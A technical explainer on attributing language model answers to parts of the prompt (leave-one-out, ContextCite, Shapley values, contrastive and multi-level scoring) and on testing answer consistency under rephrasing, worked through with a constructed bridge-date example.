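# Attributing language model outputs to prompt tokens and detecting inconsistent answers

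## What attribution scores and rephrasing tests measure

A language model is a program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, which may include instructions, documents and a question, and gets back an answer. The user has no reliable record of which parts of the prompt shaped that answer, but can look for an explanation with two kinds of test, both of which change the prompt and run the model again. Attribution methods give each part of the prompt an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the answer. Rephrasing tests reword the question and compare the answers. Both depend on how a model turns a prompt into text and how much of that process a user can see.

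### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" splits into eight tokens, including two each for "Krusty" and "Krab". The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

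The software can pick each token randomly or deterministically. In sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.9 comes up nine times in ten, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Deterministic decoding always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a less probable one.

Tests of this kind usually work with the logarithm of a probability, which is zero for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

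The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, with context C, question Q and an answer R made of n tokens:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model gives each token a high one. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, or a log-probability of −10.5. Because the absolute value means little, attribution methods compare the probability of the same answer under two versions of the prompt. They feed the answer's tokens to the model after each version and read off their probabilities, even if the model would have generated a different answer.

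### What a user can see

Anyone who runs a model with published weights (the numbers it learned in training) can do this for any text. They have white-box access, which also covers the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing each token. Customers of a closed model have black-box access, meaning they see its inputs and outputs. Some companies also return the log-probabilities of the generated tokens and of a few other likely tokens at each position, but they have been withdrawing this. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what closed models return up to early 2026, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the rules for its newer model family.

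| Model | Log-probabilities returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, with up to 20 candidates per position |
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, with up to 5 candidates |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not while reasoning is on |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, since reasoning is always on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, with up to 20 candidates |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
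| Claude models | No |

"Reasoning" here means that the model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Google appears to have withdrawn log-probabilities deliberately. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on the company's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities and are working as intended.

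*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that some closed interfaces give log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates but will not score an answer the user chooses. If the model gives a different answer once part of the prompt is removed, the user can't see the old answer's probability unless its tokens happen to be among the likely alternatives the interface reports. The paper's workaround is a weaker test that measures a related quantity. The user asks the model whether the prompt supports the proposed answer, then compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" with and without the part in question.

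A user who cannot get log-probabilities can estimate an answer's probability by running the prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this repeated sampling as the fallback, though it takes many runs instead of one. An estimate of a probability p from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), so a hundred runs estimate a probability of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. A hundred runs are almost no help in estimating a probability of 0.001, because the answer will usually not appear at all. OpenAI's reasoning models also reject the temperature setting, which complicates both kinds of test because a user cannot turn the randomness down and has to average over it.

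### Both tests on one example

Take a constructed case. A prompt contains a short passage about a bridge, and one sentence of the passage gives its opening year as 1932. The question follows: "In what year did the bridge open?" The model answers 1932, with a probability of 0.90. Now delete that sentence, leave everything else alone, and score the same answer again. Its probability is 0.15. The log-probability has dropped by

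$$\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.15 = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$$

Leave-one-out scoring, the simplest attribution method, removes one part of the prompt at a time and records the drop in the answer's log-probability. The sentence's attribution score is 1.79, or ln 6, so the answer is one-sixth as likely without it. The remaining probability of 0.15 must have another source. The training data may have mentioned the bridge, another sentence may narrow down the date, or the model may be guessing. Deleting the sentence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The score also doesn't show how likely the answer was to begin with, since a fall from 0.006 to 0.001 would give the same score.

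Next, we put the sentence back and reword the question as "What was the bridge's opening year?" This time the model answers 1923. The two questions have the same correct answer, so we can tell that at least one of the replies is wrong without knowing the correct year.

Removing a part of the prompt that the answer depends on should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. A large drop after a deletion is therefore not a fault, and it is what one would hope for when a model has been told to answer from a document. A different answer to a paraphrase is a fault whenever the question has a single right answer.

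Either test can mislead if the edit does more than intended. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that deletions can remove useful context or leave text unlike what the model normally processes. A paraphrase can change the meaning, as "When was the bridge built?" does despite looking close to the original. To guard against this, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the paraphrase and the original had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

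An answer can also change by chance. A model that gives 1932 with probability 0.90 will give some other answer in about one run out of ten, even if the prompt stays the same. A single 1923 in response to a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered. Getting 1923 in eight out of ten runs of the paraphrase would be strong evidence, because the original prompt would produce that many by chance in fewer than one in a million sets of ten runs. Faghih and colleagues avoided this problem by using deterministic decoding.

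### Where the tests come from

Attribution scores developed from saliency maps, which shade the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's decision. Sun traces the same idea in text to work from 2016 onwards that deleted words, measured gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) or fitted a simple model to the classifier's behaviour. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a language model as a classifier whose classes are tokens, so the idea was easy to extend to language models. Each answer token is a separate classification with its own score for every prompt token, so a six-token answer to an eight-token prompt produces 48 scores to keep track of.

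Rephrasing tests grew out of doubts about whether models store facts or only phrasings. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 hand-checked sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as where a person was born. A model had to fill the blank in "Homeland premiered on ..." and in "Homeland originally aired on ...", and its score was the share of pattern pairs on which it chose the same word. The best model, a version of Google's BERT, scored 61.1 percent, even though it only had to choose from a list of candidates. Later tests moved to freely written answers and to measures such as semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning.

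### Contributive and corroborative attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Contributive attribution identifies what caused a model to produce a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies what supports the statement, as a citation does. The paper applies contributive attribution only to training data, where it involves a comparison with a model trained without a given document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to text in the prompt, where the comparison only requires running the model again without that text.

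A passage corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word, paraphrases it or implies it, regardless of which model wrote the answer. Whether the passage contributed to the answer, however, depends on the particular model and prompt.

Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results, as in the bridge example. Nothing in the passage supports 1923, so a search for corroboration would find nothing. But if the model misread 1932 as 1923, deleting the sentence with the date would make 1923 less likely too, so a contributive method would identify the misread text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of misreading as a main reason to want contributive scores. If the model had instead memorised the bridge's date in training, it would answer 1932 with or without the sentence. The sentence would then score close to zero even though it fully supports the answer.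 An accurate citation therefore doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A reader who sees the 1932 sentence highlighted in yellow next to the answer 1932 will find the explanation convincing, but it would be false for the model that had memorised the date. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it invites unwarranted trust.

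Faithfulness is hard to establish because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Agreement with human judgement is a poor substitute. Sun compared explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between matching the passages that human annotators had marked and picking out text whose removal lowered the model's confidence. Attribution by deletion has the advantage that its scores come from the model's behaviour rather than human judgement. But the 1.79 in the example measures only the model's response to one edit and not its whole reasoning process.

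### Consistent and correct answers

Rephrasing tests also have a gap, because a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer to every wording. The bridge model would have passed if it had answered 1923 both times. Elazar and colleagues included an extreme case in their study, a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It is 100 percent consistent but 23.1 percent accurate. Real models do this to a lesser degree. When asked in three different phrasings who created Yahoo! Messenger, BERT wrongly chose Microsoft every time.

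Consistency is still evidence of correctness. In the ParaRel results, the two were strongly correlated across relations, and models were more consistent on facts that they got right under at least one phrasing. Inconsistency is more informative, though, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing, but conflicting answers to a question with one right answer must include an error.

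A model can answer inconsistently without its overall accuracy changing. Faghih and colleagues graded 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, first in the original wording and then by majority vote over a set of wordings. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's two grades differed for 9.7 percent of the problems, but it scored 79.2 percent both times because it gained as many right answers as it lost. For the least stable models, the grades differed on up to 23 percent of questions.

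Those were older models, none later than GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict in nine or ten of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, too wide to show that newer models no longer have the problem.

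## Choosing what an attribution score should explain

The sentence that gave the bridge's opening year scored 1.79, but that score depended on several choices: to explain the answer "1932", measure it by log-probability, leave the question and the rest of the passage in place, and treat a whole sentence as one source (a unit of the input that receives a score). Other choices would have given the same sentence a different score. A classifier requires fewer such choices because it gives one output for each input, whereas each token of a language model's answer is also input for the next.

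### The five choices

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which the paper calls a contract:

- the model score, which is the number to explain. It may be a token's probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw score that the model computes for each token before converting these scores into probabilities
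- what to hold fixed, meaning text that the model still reads but that the method neither alters nor scores
- the output to explain, such as one token, a phrase or the whole answer
- the generation process, meaning how the model builds up its answer
- the eligible inputs, meaning the parts of the input that can receive a score

The model score and the output together make up the target of the attribution.

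What an attribution score can explain depends on how the model generates text, and not every language model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked or noisy sequence and refines all of it over many steps, so it has no "next token" to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can score the words of the prompt, as with any other model, but can also score the steps by disturbing one at a time to find where the answer became fixed.

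Nguyen illustrates the other choices with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". All three maps use Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the actual text. The first map shows what helped the model predict "noir" as its next token. Both the prompt and the French words already written can receive scores, and most of the weight falls on "Le chien est" because those words narrow down what can follow. The second map shows which part of the prompt led to "noir". The French words stay in place but can't receive a score, and the weight moves to "black". The third map explains the whole French sentence by the prompt alone. It attributes the sum of the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, so "dog" can now receive weight for helping to predict "chien".

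The model, prompt, answer and method are the same for all three maps, and none of the maps is wrong.

### Weight on the model's own words

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution map if they mistake it for one that explains something else. Nguyen describes a person who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. The person runs an attribution method on the invented token, with the source document and the summary so far as input. Most of the weight lands on the words of the summary just before the token, and little on the document. The document may still have contributed to the error, because those earlier words may have come from a misread line in it. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating weight on the model's own earlier words as proof that the prompt did not matter. To check whether the document contributed, the person has to hold the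 summary fixed and score only the document, which gives a map that points to a passage in the source rather than to the way the model generates text.

To see how much weight the model's own words receive, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. When everything was eligible, the weight (counting negative scores by their size) divided as follows:

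| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |

The model's own words therefore received slightly more weight than the question. Much of the weight on formatting went to a marker at the start of the text, which tends to receive weight even though it has no content.

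Nguyen then held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt. This removed the scores of the generated tokens and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and on average fewer than three of the top five prompt tokens stayed in the top five. This is probably because the model now receives its earlier words in full throughout the calculation, so each prompt token contributes less. The exact shares come from one model, one method and short factual answers, so they may not hold for long documents.

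Holding the model's text fixed has a drawback too, because it can hide the prompt's influence on the answer. Suppose the model writes "The passage gives 1932" in its chain of thought before answering "1932". If that line stays in place, deleting the date from the passage will barely change the final answer, because the model can copy the date from that line. The passage would score near zero even though the date came from it.

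Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by passing the credit back. Their method, CAGE, scores each generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The credit that a generated sentence t gives to a prompt sentence j is then

$$c_{t,j} = d_{t,j} + \sum_{s<t} w_{t,s}\, c_{s,j}$$

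where d is the direct share of the prompt sentence, w is the share of an earlier generated sentence s, and the last factor is the credit that s itself gives to the prompt sentence.

For example, suppose a problem says that Ann has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Suppose the last step gets 0.4 of its weight directly from the third fact and 0.6 from the earlier step, which depends equally on the first two facts. Passing the earlier step's 0.6 back to those two facts gives the three facts scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Direct scores alone would give all the credit to the third fact and miss the contribution of the first two.

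Walker and Ewetz tested this on mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. For scores based on replacing sentences, passing credit back raised that proportion from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44 across four models. For scores based on Integrated Gradients, the gains were small, and two of the models showed none. The measure treats roughly equal credit as correct, which suits arithmetic better than most tasks.

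When a model uses tools in a conversation, the chain from a claim back to its origin can be much longer. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund." Ordinary attribution puts the most weight on the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The claim depended on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record, which the agent had combined several turns earlier. The paper's method attributes the claim to earlier turns, then attributes those turns to still earlier ones, until it reaches something the model did not write. On a set of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18 to 87 percent on average, using two attention-based scoring methods. However, language models wrote the reference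 answers, so the figures measure agreement with an annotated trail of information, not with the model's internal process.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The choice of model score changes the ranking of the inputs about as much as the choice of what to hold fixed. Nguyen compared three scores for the same token, keeping everything else the same. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability.

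The logit differs from the others because it ignores competing tokens. If z is the logit of token i, its log-probability is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A source that raises every logit by the same amount therefore raises the logit of the answer without making the answer any more likely.

The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since one always rises with the other. Integrated Gradients adds up small changes along a path, and a small change in probability equals the change in log-probability multiplied by the current probability. Steps where the output token is already likely therefore get more weight when the target is probability. Leave-one-out scoring avoids this problem because it compares only the full prompt with the prompt after a deletion, and whichever deletion lowers the probability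 most also lowers the log-probability most.

### Explaining one answer against another

A plain target covers everything that made a token likely, including grammar. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates the problem using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain methods often put the most weight on the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a form ending in "-ing" follows, but "crying" and "walking" would fit as well. Explaining why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", while comparing "barking" with "walking" highlights "stop".

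Their contrastive target is the model's score for the chosen token minus its score for an alternative. With deletion, a source's attribution score is the drop in the chosen token's score minus the drop in the alternative's. If the model's scores are logits, this equals the drop in the log of the chosen token's probability divided by the alternative's, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels.

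We can apply this to the bridge by explaining 1932 against 1923, with invented probabilities for 1923 and for the shortened question.

| Text deleted | Probability of 1932 | Probability of 1923 | Plain score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.03 | | |
| "In what year" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0 |
| The sentence with the date | 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.79 | 2.48 |

Without "In what year" in the prompt, the model may no longer give a year, so both years lose two-thirds of their probability. The plain score counts this drop as a contribution to 1932. The contrastive score is zero, because those words don't favour 1932 over 1923.

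Yin and Neubig tested their scores on 12 kinds of grammatical choice in which a known word determines the correct form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "were". Contrastive scores generally identified the determining word better than plain scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation, 63.1 percent with plain deletion scores and 64.6 percent with contrastive ones. The difference in perceived usefulness was much larger. The students called 46.5 percent of the plain explanations useful, compared with 64.9 percent of the contrastive ones, so contrastive explanations may appeal to people partly because they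 seem plausible.

The benefit of a contrastive explanation can disappear when the model has few options. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations for text classifiers. When the labels were positive and negative reviews, the two kinds selected almost exactly the same words, because evidence for one label is also evidence against the other. Even when the labels were five medical occupations, both kinds matched human highlighting about equally well. A contrastive target is therefore most useful for open-ended text, when there is a particular alternative to ask about, and adds little for a yes-or-no question.

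The analyst also has to find a sensible alternative token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a model's wrong token by contrasting it with a correct one. They accepted an alternative only if the model reached a correct answer after it, and could not find one for 37 to 68 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark. A looser rule might be enough, because when they tried other plausible alternatives on 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. Feng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, subtract probabilities instead of logits, so the analyst has to state which model score is used even for a contrastive explanation.

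### Tokens, words, sentences or passages

Tokens are the most detailed sources, but often poor ones. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the example of "sp" and "ending", two tokens that mean little unless joined as "spending". Removing "Palm" from the name of a city in Florida leaves a place that doesn't exist, and the model may react to the oddity instead of the missing information. The library therefore lets users define their own sources, such as a person's name, city or occupation.

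Larger sources keep more of the context. In an example from *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), a film review contains the word "worst", and only the full sentence shows that it refers to the villain and not the screenplay. The paper suggests using words as sources for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend on each other.

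Research on citations also suggests that a single sentence is often too small a unit. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from long documents and cite numbered blocks of text. Citation quality usually peaked with blocks of four to eight sentences. One reason they propose is that one sentence may name a person and the next give the fact about them. This is only indirect evidence about attribution scores, because the models wrote the citations themselves and the study tested whether the cited text supported the claim. But deletion also suffers when sentences depend on each other, since removing the sentence with the name leaves a "he" that refers to no one.

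The best size also depends on the scoring method. In a small comparison by Tang and colleagues, scores based on average attention found more of the original sources with sentences than with words, probably because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words but needed far more computation.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) proposes working from large units of text to small ones, which gives detail without too many model runs. In a document of 20 paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words, deleting every word in turn takes 2,000 runs. Scoring the paragraphs, then the sentences of the top paragraph, then the words of the top sentence takes 45. This shortcut can miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs, because deleting either paragraph leaves the fact in the other.

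If a method scores tokens and the analyst wants scores for sentences, the ranking also depends on how the token scores are combined. Adding them ranks a sentence of 30 tokens scoring 0.1 each, for a total of 3.0, above a short sentence whose total of 2.0 comes from a single token. Taking the highest token score reverses the order.

### What to report

With so many choices, two methods can easily give different explanations of the same answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking three things in order before treating a difference as a real disagreement: that both methods explain the same output with sources of the same size, that both treat missing sources the same way, and that neither result would change with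 more computation.

They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they don't present as an agreed standard. They wrote it for attribution in general and regard the right output and source size for language models as open questions. A version for language models, combining their items with Nguyen's choices, might look like this for the bridge.

| What to state | Bridge example |
|---|---|
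| Model, version and full prompt | The model's name, the passage and the question, with any system prompt and template |
| Output and model score | The answer "1932", by log-probability |
| Alternative, if any | None |
| What stays fixed | The question, the other sentences and the text of the answer |
| Eligible sources and their size | Sentences of the passage |
| How a source is removed | Deletion, with nothing in its place |
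| How scores are combined or rescaled | No rescaling, and negative scores keep their sign |
| Number of runs and any randomness | One run with the full prompt and one per deleted sentence, with no sampling |
| Mathematical guarantees | None that the scores add up to the answer's log-probability |
| Checks on the scores | None yet, so their faithfulness is unknown |
| Known weaknesses | A second sentence with the same date would hide the effect of the first |

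## Scoring prompt parts by removing them

Leave-one-out scoring worked for the bridge passage, where one sentence gave the date. It takes more care with long prompts, which need many runs, and with sources that repeat or depend on each other.

### Leave-one-out and its cost

For a context C that contains the source s_i, a question Q and an answer R, the leave-one-out score of that source is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

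A source's score is positive if it made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one for each deletion. With long documents, this can take far more compute than generating the answer did. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines four shortcuts to reduce the compute needed.

The first shortcut, key-value caching, stores the model's internal values for each token so they can be reused. These values don't depend on later tokens, so deleting sentence 60 leaves the values for sentences 1 to 59 unchanged. Caching saves about half of the computation in theory, and it made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no effect on the scores.

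The second shortcut is to score paragraphs before sentences, as in the earlier example of a 20-paragraph document. AttriBoT also removes the low-scoring paragraphs from the prompt before it scores the sentences, which makes the later runs shorter. This works if the drop from deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the drops from deleting its sentences one by one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the two correlated at 0.97.

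The other two shortcuts use a smaller model from the same family. In the first, the small model is given the large model's answer and computes the leave-one-out scores in its place. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. In the second, the small model only picks a shortlist of sentences, which the large model then scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85 percent of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

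Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The correlations show how closely the shortcuts reproduce exact leave-one-out scores, but not whether those scores explain the answer well.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, make the number of runs independent of the prompt's length. They give each token a setting from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully hidden) that gradually blocks the model's attention to that token. The derivatives of the log-probability with respect to these settings, taken at the full prompt, predict the effect of hiding each token. First derivatives give a linear prediction for every token at once. The method then estimates higher derivatives from random combinations of settings to correct for curvature, and runs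 exact deletions only for the few tokens with the least certain estimates.

The number of runs depends on how much error the analyst will accept, and halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method using the same kind of query can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly, a condition they call stability. They found behaviour consistent with this condition in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method needs gradients, and therefore white-box access, and each of its runs takes more computation than an ordinary run.

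### ContextCite: deleting sources at random

Leave-one-out always compares the full context with one that lacks a single source. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at a time and works out afterwards which deletions mattered. It follows LIME, a method from 2016 that explains a classifier's prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered inputs. ContextCite works as follows:

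1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and keep the model's original answer. To explain one statement in a longer answer, also keep the text that precedes it.
2. Pick a random subset of the sources, giving each one an even chance of staying, and delete the rest.
3. Feed the model the shortened context, the question and the original answer. Read off the answer's probability p and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
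4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random subsets.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources present in each run.
6. Use the surrogate's weights as the attribution scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds, which they call the logit-scaled probability, because a linear model can predict any number while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a whole answer are not the same as the logits a model computes for single tokens. Using log-odds also puts the scores on a different scale from leave-one-out scores. When the probability of "1932" fell from 0.90 to 0.15 in the bridge example, its log-probability dropped by 1.79, but its log-odds dropped by 3.93, from 2.20 to −1.73. For long answers the two scales nearly agree, because the answer's probability p is tiny and 1 − p is close to 1.

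The fitting method in step 5 is LASSO, a form of linear regression that favours weights of zero. Up to scaling, it chooses the weights w and a baseline b that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} (y_k - b - w \cdot v_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

where y_k is the log-odds in run k and v_k is a list with a 1 for each source present and a 0 for each source deleted. The first sum measures how badly the surrogate predicts the runs. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and the analyst sets its strength, λ.

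The penalty lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite explained the answer with 32 random ablations. Ordinary regression can't do this, because 32 equations with 99 unknowns (98 weights and the baseline) have infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly. LASSO picks a solution in which most weights are zero.

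Such a solution is likely to be right if only a few sentences matter. If a single sentence determines the answer, the log-odds will be high in the runs that include it and low in the others. An irrelevant sentence will match this pattern in only about half of the 32 runs, so the regression can tell the two sentences apart. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and the results fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

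To check how common such cases are, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was often small in both news summaries and answers to factual questions, even when the context was long. An answer that draws a little from every sentence, such as a description of a whole report's tone, would need more runs.

Random deletion can also detect repeated information that leave-one-out misses. If two sentences give the date, deleting only one changes nothing, but both are missing from about a quarter of ContextCite's runs. The answer becomes less likely in those runs, so both sentences can receive positive weights. This advantage shrinks with each extra copy. If five sentences give the date, all five are missing from only one run in 32 on average, so a surrogate fitted to 32 runs could easily fail to capture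 their effect.

### Two sentences that repeat or complete each other

This constructed example shows what a single score per source can hide. A passage has two relevant sentences, A and B, and the answer is again 1932. In the first version, A is "The bridge opened in 1932" and B is "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932," so either sentence is enough. In the second version, A is "The bridge opened in the same year as the station" and B is "The station opened in 1932," so the model needs both. To keep the arithmetic simple, scores here are differences in probability.

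| | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1932 with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction between A and B | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The two sentences together raise the probability by 0.8 in both versions. When either one alone is enough, leave-one-out scores both at zero, the same as sentences that have no effect. When both are needed, it scores each at 0.8, so the scores add up to twice the total effect.

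Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect exactly among the sources. A source's Shapley value is the change it causes when the sources are added to an empty context one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the first version, the sentence added first causes a change of 0.8 and the other causes none. In the second version, the sentence added last causes the change of 0.8. Each sentence comes first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.4 in both versions.

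For n sources, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give a formula that is equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where v(S) is the value of the target when only the sources in S are present, and the sum covers every subset S that does not include source i.

The Shapley values show that both sentences matter, but they are the same in both versions. To tell whether the sentences repeat or complete each other, the analyst needs an interaction score, which compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

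$$I(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

This gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 when either sentence is enough and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 when both are needed. A negative interaction means the sources overlap, and a positive one means their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Ignoring interactions can lead to a wrong conclusion about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate information that a model took from the prompt from information it learned in training. The rule sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. A source counts as support from the prompt if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of sources. If no source has a positive score, the rule attributes everything to the model's own knowledge. It would make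 this attribution when either sentence alone is enough to support the answer, even though the passage raised the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule can also make the opposite error, because if any score is positive, at least one source must reach a share of 1/k, even if its effect is negligible. An analyst can catch both errors by also deleting the whole passage and checking how much the probability drops.

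Exact Shapley values are rarely practical because they require a run for every subset of the sources. Twenty sources have about a million subsets, and 98 have about 3 × 10²⁹. Analysts can estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the sources, but with 98 sources each ordering still takes up to 99 runs.

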